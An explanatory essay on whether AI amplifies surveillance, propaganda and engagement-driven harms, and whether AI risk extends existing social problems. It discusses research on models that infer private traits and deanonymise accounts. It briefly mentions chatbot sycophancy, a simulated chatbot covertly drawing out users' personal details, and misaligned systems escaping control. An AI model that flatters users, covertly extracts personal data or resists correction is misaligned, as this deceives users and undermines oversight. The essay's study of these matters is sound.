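# Does AI Amplify the Harms of Capitalism and Propaganda, and Is AI Risk an Extension of Existing Social Problems?

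## What does it mean to say that AI amplifies existing harms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgement, such as writing text, recognising faces, choosing the next video a viewer sees and, increasingly, carrying out long tasks on a computer without help. Many critics worry that it will strengthen existing harms, such as spying by firms and states, businesses that make their money by selling attention, propaganda, and the concentration of wealth. Others worry about machines escaping human control. People disagree about how the two worries are related. The *extension view* is that AI risk is best understood as a set of existing social problems that AI makes worse. The *novelty view* is that advanced AI brings serious dangers that do not come from existing social problems, and so might remain even after a good deal of social reform.

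The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave an often-quoted statement of the extension view in 2021, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought the same of most fears about technology. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the question had been whether people should fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI, so the remark covers much more than layoffs. It also depends on Chiang's separate opinion, which he argued in a magazine article at about the same time, that AI programs which keep designing better versions of themselves are implausible. Someone who finds them plausible has less reason to accept the remark.

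*Ted Chiang*, a post on the blog Kottke, reproduces Chiang's argument from the transcript. Chiang thinks people would fear new technology much less if the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, childcare for everyone and perhaps a basic income. Most of what they fear, he argues, is that companies will use technology to cut costs at their expense. He grants that not all technology would be benign in such a world, but says people could at least judge it on its merits. The thought experiment works well for fears about unemployment. It is less clear that it addresses the fear Klein had asked about, since a generous welfare state does not by itself make a machine easier to switch off.

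In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders returned to the remark and tried to sort the fears into two groups. They count it as a technological problem when a model mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick. They treat who pays for the energy, who bears the environmental damage and whether publishers lose their content and revenue as questions about incentives in a capitalist system. Their example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.

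Schneier and Sanders conclude that a society can make choices about AI separately from choices about its economy. They point to Chinese developers, who work under a different political system and give away smaller, cheaper open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run or modify. They also cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built without seeking profit, using public computers, licensed data and hydropower. They therefore prefer general reforms, such as taxation and antitrust enforcement, to a pause in AI research.

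The two groups of problems are less separate than this suggests. One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. Schneier and Sanders class it as a technological problem, but they explain it by developers' choice to train for customer satisfaction. It seems to be both technological and commercial, since the training method makes the fault possible and a commercial motive helps to keep it there. Better engineering or different incentives might fix a fault of this kind, but we can't tell which would work from how the fault is classified.

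### Older accounts of the same harms

Most of the literature on these harms is older than chatbots. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon was writing about the design of organisations, but his point also explains why attention has a price. In the *attention economy*, firms compete for people's time and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers. They usually judge their success by *engagement*, the use of a product as measured in clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

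Propaganda, in the plain sense, is organised communication meant to move opinion in the interest of whoever pays for or directs it. In 1988 the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky asked how a press without a censor could nevertheless serve government and business. Herman and Chomsky, in *Manufacturing Consent*, answered with a "propaganda model" in which news passes through five filters:

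- the concentrated ownership, wealth and profit motive of the big media firms;
- advertising as their main income;
- reliance on government, business and the experts whom these fund and approve;
- "flak", meaning complaints and pressure that punish unwelcome coverage;
- anticommunism, the shared creed of the time.

News coverage becomes slanted because many people act separately under the same pressures, without anyone having to give orders. Critics reply that the model leaves too little room for journalists' own judgement and for readers who do not believe what they read.

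*Surveillance capitalism*, the newest of these ideas, is a term from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School for making money by recording people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it. *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015) starts from her observation in 1980s workplaces that a computer that automates a job also records it, down to the keystrokes and bathroom breaks. She then reads two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who says a firm can use such records to extract and analyse data, write contracts that depend on closer monitoring, personalise its services and continually experiment on its users. Zuboff argues that these practices form a new way of accumulating wealth, and she denies that the technology made it inevitable. In her reading, Google's chairman presented a business decision as a fact about machines when he said in 2009 that search engines "do retain this information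 for some time".

Zuboff's critics mainly dispute whether firms can steer behaviour as well as she supposes. Advertising research gives them some support. *Don't Panic Yet* (Felix Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a review in which a one per cent increase in advertising spending typically raised sales by about 0.1 per cent. However, the review's data end in 2004, before most of the targeting that Zuboff describes.

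### Three claims in one slogan

Herman, Chomsky and Zuboff all trace the harm to institutions, and the extension view takes over that habit of explanation. Applied to AI, it tends to run together three claims that need separate support:

- **Empirical:** AI makes existing harms worse.
- **Explanatory:** existing social causes explain AI risk better than anything about the technology does.
- **Practical:** effort should therefore go to *social reform*, meaning changes to general institutions (competition, privacy, labour, tax and media law) that are not specific to AI.

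Some terms from *AI safety*, the technical and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, especially highly capable ones, help explain how a person could accept the empirical claim and reject the explanatory one. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. Because nobody can write down everything they intend, developers train a system towards a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. If clicks stand in for benefit to the user, for example, the system may become very good at producing clicks without benefiting users. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misalignment need not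 lead to loss of control, and loss of control need not be existential. Much ordinary chatbot misbehaviour is misalignment that a developer can fix quickly.

An engineer could agree that AI is making fraud and spying worse, but think the gravest danger is a misaligned system too capable for anyone to stop. This engineer would blame the difficulty of specifying goals and of checking what a system has learned, and would expect a publicly owned laboratory to face the same difficulty. The engineer might be wrong about that, but the position is consistent.

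The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic come close to accepting the explanatory claim and rejecting the practical one. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that both groups of founders feared what corporations like Google and Meta would do with AI, possibly with catastrophic results. Their diagnosis was social, but their remedy was to start new laboratories that they thought the public could trust, which left in place the market in which all the laboratories compete. Schneier and Sanders think that market incentives then captured the new laboratories too. If so, the founders underestimated the problem they had identified. But even a correct diagnosis does not determine where effort should go, because a person may believe that competition between firms is the root problem, doubt that anyone can reform it in time,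 and therefore work on technical safeguards.

Other writers combine these claims differently. Felix Simon and Altay largely reject the empirical claim for elections, arguing that AI influenced the 2024 votes much less than many had predicted. But they accept part of the practical conclusion, because they think alarm about AI draws attention away from structural threats such as voter disenfranchisement. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue for the explanatory claim and treat "AI" as a scapegoat for systemic problems that cause the public's justified anxiety. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, gives a reason for putting reform first that does not depend on AI risk, which is that surveillance capitalism "obstructs solutions to all other crises".

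### Four tests of amplification

Amplification is an increase in an existing harm, in reach, strength or persistence, compared with what would have happened without AI. A crude formula shows what one would have to measure. For a given harm, let

$$H = n \times s \times t,$$

where $n$ is the number of people it affects, $s$ is how badly it affects each of them at any one time, and $t$ is how long it lasts before someone puts it right. AI amplifies the harm if $H$ is larger with AI than it would have been without. So one asks whether AI makes the harm wider in reach, stronger per person or harder to correct. People usually begin with another test, whether AI makes the harm cheaper to inflict. Cost does not appear in the formula. It matters a great deal if it pushes up one of the other quantities, and otherwise it only saves the wrongdoer money.

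Still, falling cost is the common reason to expect amplification. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance drops about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score over three years on five benchmarks, which are standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, computing that costs a fraudster $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

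The direction of the price trend is more certain than its exact rate. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and closer to fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of answering exam questions is also a poor proxy for the price of committing a crime. A fraud or an influence campaign needs accounts, hosting and some way to reach its victims, and none of these gets cheaper when a model's answers to physics questions do.

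Each test needs a comparison with a world without AI, and omitting it causes a different error in each. The cost test should compare AI with the cheapest method that already existed. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) note in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fact-checkers struggle less with AI fakes than with cropped pictures and real photographs in a false context, which cost next to nothing. The reach test must account for displacement, because a reader who sees a false story from a machine might otherwise have seen one from a person, in which case $n$ has not changed.

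To judge whether AI makes a harm stronger, we have to compare it with what advertisers, swindlers and flatterers did before chatbots. We also have to consider that AI can improve honest material. People see much more reliable news than misinformation, and Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would therefore have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. AI may also make harms harder to correct, and a common example is the "liar's dividend", the chance to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. But Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, so only the deniability AI has added since then counts as amplification. The doctor's assistant is a clearer example, because a practice that has dismissed four doctors out of five cannot quickly hire them back, even if everybody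 agrees that the dismissals were a mistake. Here too, only the dismissals that would not have happened anyway count as amplification.

We also have to specify which AI the imaginary world lacks. Luccioni and LaCroix complain, with some justice, that the word "AI" covers methods, products and speculative future machines. A world without chatbots would still have social media's ranking algorithms, so a harm may look old compared with that world but new compared with a world that has neither.

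### Why cheap supply need not mean more harm

Herbert Simon's point about attention suggests that producing more propaganda may not lead people to read more of it. Suppose a propagandist used to put out 1,000 posts, each read by 50 people, and can now put out 13,000 for the same money. If the audience spends no more time on such material than before, each post gets about four readers and the total stays at 50,000 readings. (The numbers are invented, and a real propagandist could do better by taking readers from someone else.) Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier argue more generally that misinformation was already abundant and free, that most people consumed very little of it, and that a small, very active group consumed most of it. They infer that demand is the limit and that extra supply will mostly go unread. They rely mainly on evidence from rich democracies, and they wrote in 2023 about much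 weaker models, so their doubts about quality and personalisation may be out of date, though the argument from finite attention does not depend on how good the models are.

Computer security offers a test outside media. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos appeared. Finding flaws had evidently become much easier. But *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) reports polls from June and September 2026 that show no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. This suggests that making flaws easier to find is not enough on its own to harm ordinary people. One likely reason is that defenders know about disclosed flaws and can repair them.

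AI could still have added to the harm. The polls compare June with September, but isolating AI's effect would require comparing September with a September without AI, in which incidents might have fallen. Three months is also a short time, and a survey of individuals can miss an attack on a company. The case does show that we can't infer greater harm merely from cheaper means of causing it.

That inference is much safer for some harms than for others, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what used to limit the harm. Cheap text may change little if the obstacle was winning an audience, but AI may change a lot if the obstacle was wages. For example, a secret police force that can record every telephone call but cannot pay enough people to listen is limited only by labour, and it can harm callers without needing their attention.

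## Does AI make surveillance cheaper and more powerful?

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a country of some 16 million, and they still depended on an even larger number of informers. Since then phones, browsers and cameras have made it very cheap to collect information about people, and a government need not collect it itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

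Reading the records remained expensive. A million hours of recorded telephone calls would occupy 500 people for a year, at 2,000 working hours each, if they did nothing but listen. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take over this work in three steps:

1. They turn speech, images and ordinary prose into notes that a computer can search and compare.
2. They infer facts that nobody stated, such as a home city from a turn of phrase.
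3. They link records from different places that concern the same person.

Amodei worries most about the last step, because individually harmless records can be combined into a picture of someone's whole life.

Stored records can be read years later, so an archive that was too expensive to read ten years ago may be worth reading now. People who find worries about surveillance exaggerated often reply that most collected data goes unused, but that reply was stronger when reading the data was expensive.

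### Inferring what people did not disclose

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well language models could infer personal facts from 520 public Reddit profiles. They read the comments and labelled up to eight facts about each writer, including age, sex, location and income, then asked nine models to infer the same facts. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the human labels 85.5 per cent of the time. Its agreement with the labels was highest for sex (98 per cent) and lowest for income (63 per cent). In one illustration, a writer complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

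The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that the models did it at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times faster, which comes to roughly half an hour.

The 85.5 per cent figure measures how well a model can replace a careful human reader, not how often it would be right about a random person. The researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, dropped the labels they were unsure of, and could not check the rest against the writers' real lives. But a secret police force that is short of readers mainly needs a way to replace them.

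### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Models can also work out who is behind an anonymous account, which researchers call *deanonymisation*. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn pages from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers removed the names and links and asked an AI agent with web access who each person was. It named 226 of them correctly, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. At that price, trying 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000.

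Lermen and colleagues also compared language models with an older statistical method. The task was to find a known person's account among about 89,000 while getting no more than one guess in a hundred wrong. The older method found 0.1 per cent of the accounts, and the language models found 45.1 per cent.

The gap is much smaller for data in tables. Researchers showed in 2006 that they could re-identify Netflix customers from film ratings published without names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to that problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using very little data on each customer. Their AI agents recovered 79.2 per cent of the identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical method. Tables were not very safe even before language models, which mainly add the ability to identify people from ordinary writing.

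The number of people this exposes depends heavily on whom researchers test. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used newer models on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and on 822 synthetic interviews modelled on people who had publicised themselves online.

| Study | People to identify | Share identified |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn | 67% |
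| Lermen and colleagues | Reddit users, from their comments in two sets of film forums | 8.5% |
| Wen and Li | Synthetic interviewees based on public figures and professionals | up to 48% |
| Wen and Li | Participants in real anonymised interviews | 3.4% |

The high figures come from people who had little wish to hide. The 3.4 per cent figure includes only matches Wen and Li could verify without knowing the true identities, so the real share may be higher. The models also found people much more often when they had written more. In the film test, they found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

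Another common objection is that surveillance systems predict badly. Suppose the police look for 1,000 future attackers among 10 million people, using software that correctly classifies 99 per cent of both attackers and non-attackers. It will flag 990 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an attacker. This is a good reason to doubt that mass surveillance will provide the security its buyers hope for. But the surveillance can still do harm, because the innocent people it flags may lose their jobs or get visits from the police.

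The objection also applies less to identification than to forecasting, because the software can give no answer when a match is uncertain. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could still find about 9 per cent of the matches, with nine in ten of its guesses correct.

AI can also protect privacy, for example by pointing out which phrases in a draft give its author away. Wen and Li found that the record of a successful attack helps to locate such phrases. So far, however, attacks have been more effective than defences. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymiser over the Reddit comments, GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86. In Wen and Li's test, at least one model could still identify 85.3 per cent of a sample of previously identifiable interviewees after names and places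 were masked. Swapping real details for plausible false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy, but few people want to publish false statements about themselves. None of these tools can alter copies that others have already made of old posts.

### Prices, advertising and work

*Surveillance pricing* means using data about particular customers to set the prices they see. The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection and competition agency, published its staff's first findings on the practice that January, using documents from Mastercard, Accenture and other firms. Retailers can track details as small as mouse movements and goods left in an online basket, and tailor prices to them. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the announcement that retailers "frequently" use personal information this way. But *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm BCLP,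 notes that the main staff paper discusses only hypothetical cases. The findings are therefore better evidence that the tools exist than that retailers use them frequently.

Later that year, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union on a field test, published as *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). They recruited 437 shoppers in four cities to put the same goods from the same store into their baskets on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. The shoppers often saw different prices. For example, a box of crackers in Seattle was $3.99 for some and $4.89 for others, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

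The test did not show that Instacart personalised its prices, because assigning prices at random would produce the same pattern. To rule that out, the investigators would have had to show that prices varied with some trait of the shoppers. Instacart replied in a statement to CBS (2025) that prices never changed in real time and that retailers have long tested prices in physical stores. It stopped the tests on 22 December, as the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Random tests can help a seller learn how much customers will pay without profiling any of them.

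Personalised prices can also favour poorer buyers. Suppose an item costs a shop $4, and one customer would pay $12 for it while a poorer one would pay $7. With a single price, the shop does best to charge $12 and lose the poorer customer, because it earns $8 that way and only $6 by selling to both at $7. If it can tell them apart, it can offer the poorer one a price of $6.50, and nobody is worse off. But a person may accept a high price because they have no car and can't shop elsewhere, rather than because they are wealthy. A shop can use the same data to identify both poorer customers and those with few alternatives, and competition largely determines which of these facts it can exploit. Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but customers must still find a better price themselves.

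A company may learn more about people from their conversations with chatbots than from their shopping baskets. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* warned in November 2024 that chat logs, which can include questions about health, would interest advertisers. In October 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics to target advertisements. That promise offers some protection, but the Reddit experiment suggests that a model could still infer a sensitive fact from a conversation about something else.

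Removing users' names from the logs may not protect them much. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a chatbot company could recognise who wrote anonymised messages, and found that using software to rewrite the messages made almost no difference. A chatbot might also try to draw personal details out of its users. Staab and colleagues simulated one with hidden instructions to find out where its users lived, how old they were and what sex they were, and it guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time. The "users" were also copies of GPT-4, told not to reveal these details, so real people might give away more or less.

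The same bottleneck protected employees. Employers could already log keystrokes in the 1980s, as Zuboff observed, but somebody had to judge what the logs meant. A call-centre supervisor who once listened to a few calls a week can now have software transcribe and score every call. Good evidence is scarcer on how widely employers do this than on what the models can do. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) refers to evidence that Instacart treats workers much as it treated shoppers, but its experiments tested only shoppers.

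Workers face a different risk from identification. Many people in Anthropic's interviews described how they use AI in their jobs, and an employer who could match names to transcripts would learn what staff say when they think their employer won't find out. European law gives workers partial protection from surveillance. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not prohibit software that scores what workers say or how fast they work.

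### Surveillance by governments

Some evidence from China suggests that AI helps a government control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of political unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. The paper found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial recognition software, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then innovated more, so demand for political control helped improve the technology.

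This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because it concerns actual governments and protests. However, the authorities also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the software may not account for all of the effect. The count of incidents also relies on news reports, and a government that is good at preventing protests may also be good at preventing reports of them. The order of events matters for the extension view because the authorities already wanted to suppress protest before AI made them better at it.

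In the United States, the main dispute of 2026 was over what the Defense Department would be allowed to do with Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

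Amodei argued that some of the surveillance Anthropic feared is legal only because the law does not yet account for software that can assemble scattered records automatically. Anthropic did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work. In a brief supporting Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, described how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

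The department's supporters argued that an accountable government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools within the law. Their case did not rest on any wish to spy on Americans. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, for the administration, saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, objected to a company's "private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Its weak point is its reliance on lawfulness, because Anthropic complained that the law permits too much.

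On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the company's refusal prompted the declaration. The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

- **San Francisco, August:** a federal judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The department may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
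- **Washington, September:** an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users. It held that the department had acted over an essential contract term, and not over the company's political views.

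Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the second case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

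The lawsuits are about whether the government may exclude a supplier, and a win for Anthropic would not make mass surveillance with AI illegal. The dispute also has not shown that such surveillance was under way. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not yet hindered the military's use of Claude.

### Applying the four tests

AI makes surveillance much cheaper when the material is ordinary writing or speech. The cheapest earlier method that worked was a human reader, who cost about a hundred times as much in the Reddit experiment. AI saves less on structured databases, because cheap methods for matching records already existed.

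Lower cost should widen the reach of surveillance, because investigators had to choose their targets when each one took hours of work. At $4 a name, they can try everybody. But the experiments show only that this is possible, and police forces and data brokers rarely publish how many people they examine. The Chinese purchases are the best evidence in this section that governments do expand their use of such tools, but those purchases were of facial recognition, which is older than chatbots.

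It is less clear that AI makes surveillance worse for each person under it. Lermen and colleagues say their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, so a dissident who already had a team of officers investigating them may be no worse off. Shoppers could end up better or worse off. The big change is for people whose files nobody used to read, and that is mostly a change in how many people surveillance reaches.

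Surveillance harms look harder to correct with AI. Nobody can make a person anonymous again after someone has published their name. Two of the five strongest performers in Wen and Li's test were open-weight models, which no company can withdraw once people have copies. Replacing a large staff with software also removes a kind of safeguard, because clerks and officers can leak, refuse or resign. Anthropic's refusal created a similar obstacle for the government, but it binds only one supplier. A law requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying location records would restrict them whichever model they used.

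## Do engagement and advertising incentives turn AI against its users?

Many companies that collect personal data use it to keep people on a product and show them advertisements. A social network earns more when its users scroll for longer, so it has AI choose the posts most likely to keep them scrolling. The worry is that time on the app is a proxy objective, and a system good enough at increasing it may do so at the users' expense, even if nobody at the company wishes them harm.

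### What happens to the things a target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. In its model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, all of which people value. Someone gives a machine a target that depends on only $J$ of these attributes, where $J < L$, and the machine raises that target as far as it can. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

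If this process settles, every attribute missing from the target ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on one that the target includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

That alone need not leave people worse off, because the gains might be worth the sacrifice. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the losses must win. Write $U(s)$ for the value of a state $s$ to people, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the requirement that the resources suffice. The main condition is that, for every level of value $u$, the set

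$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to bring this about, since each further gain in an attribute then matters less than the last. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, any fixed target that leaves something out will eventually push people below whatever level of value one cares to name, and a different algorithm will not prevent it.

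The paper's example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. In the simulation, total value rose at first and later fell, whichever two of these goals the feed pursued. Profit is not part of the theorem, but commerce can influence which goals the feed is set to pursue, because a company needs revenue and can measure it easily, while community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

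A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the turning point. Suppose a user has 100 units of attention, of which $e$ go to engagement with an app and $w = 100 - e$ go to things that support wellbeing, such as sleep and friends. The true value to the user is

$$V = \sqrt{e} + \sqrt{w},$$

and the app's algorithm maximises $e$ alone.

| Engagement $e$ | Wellbeing $w$ | Value to the user $V$ |
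|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Up to $e = 50$, the company and the user both gain. By $e = 90$, the user is back where they started, although engagement has grown ninefold, and the last unit of engagement reduces the user's wellbeing by about nine times as much as the first unit raised it. The company's own measure rises throughout, so it does not show that the user starts to lose after 50. The damage stops at 10 only because wellbeing cannot fall below zero in this example.

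Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to limit side effects by making the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example this would be safe but useless, because fixing $w$ at 90 leaves no spare attention for $e$. It is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep revising the target so that it always contains what people currently care about most. If the machine also doesn't waste resources, it does some good for a while, and people change the target before the benefit runs out. In the example they would stop rewarding engagement at 50. This remedy works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its target.

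The theorem cannot tell us which side of the turning point a real product is on, so we need evidence about actual products.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds are unusually good for testing this because researchers can compare an AI-ranked feed with a chronological one, which needs no AI and shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's algorithmic timeline with a chronological one in February 2023. The algorithm of Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated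 all these tweets in random order.

The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings within the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. This could mean that Twitter had passed the turning point for political tweets but not for tweets in general.

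Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, and it was less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came mostly from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated wishes are therefore a proxy too, and they may leave out something that a democracy needs. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. However, the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, far fewer than a platform has.

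The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between outside academics and Meta. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. Participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The chronological feed therefore cut time on the platforms by about a fifth, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

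Other experiments from the same collaboration gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a test on 23,377 users in which cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect either.

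Two later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran one without the company's help. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and rearranged the feed before the user saw it. For a week in summer 2024, some of the 1,256 participants saw about 91 per cent fewer of these posts, and others saw about 23 per cent more.

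Participants who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise (for the first group, anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees fits the data), and nobody knows whether the change would last. The effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but were gone by the final survey.

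*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

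### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues have a good explanation for why their result differs from Meta's. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists whose posts it had shown them. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow such accounts, so they keep seeing much of the same material. The Meta experiment only switched an algorithm off, and it may have come too late to undo the algorithm's earlier effects. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, made a similar objection in an interview published by Stars and Stripes (2023), saying that thousands of users had already joined enormous groups by the time the test began.

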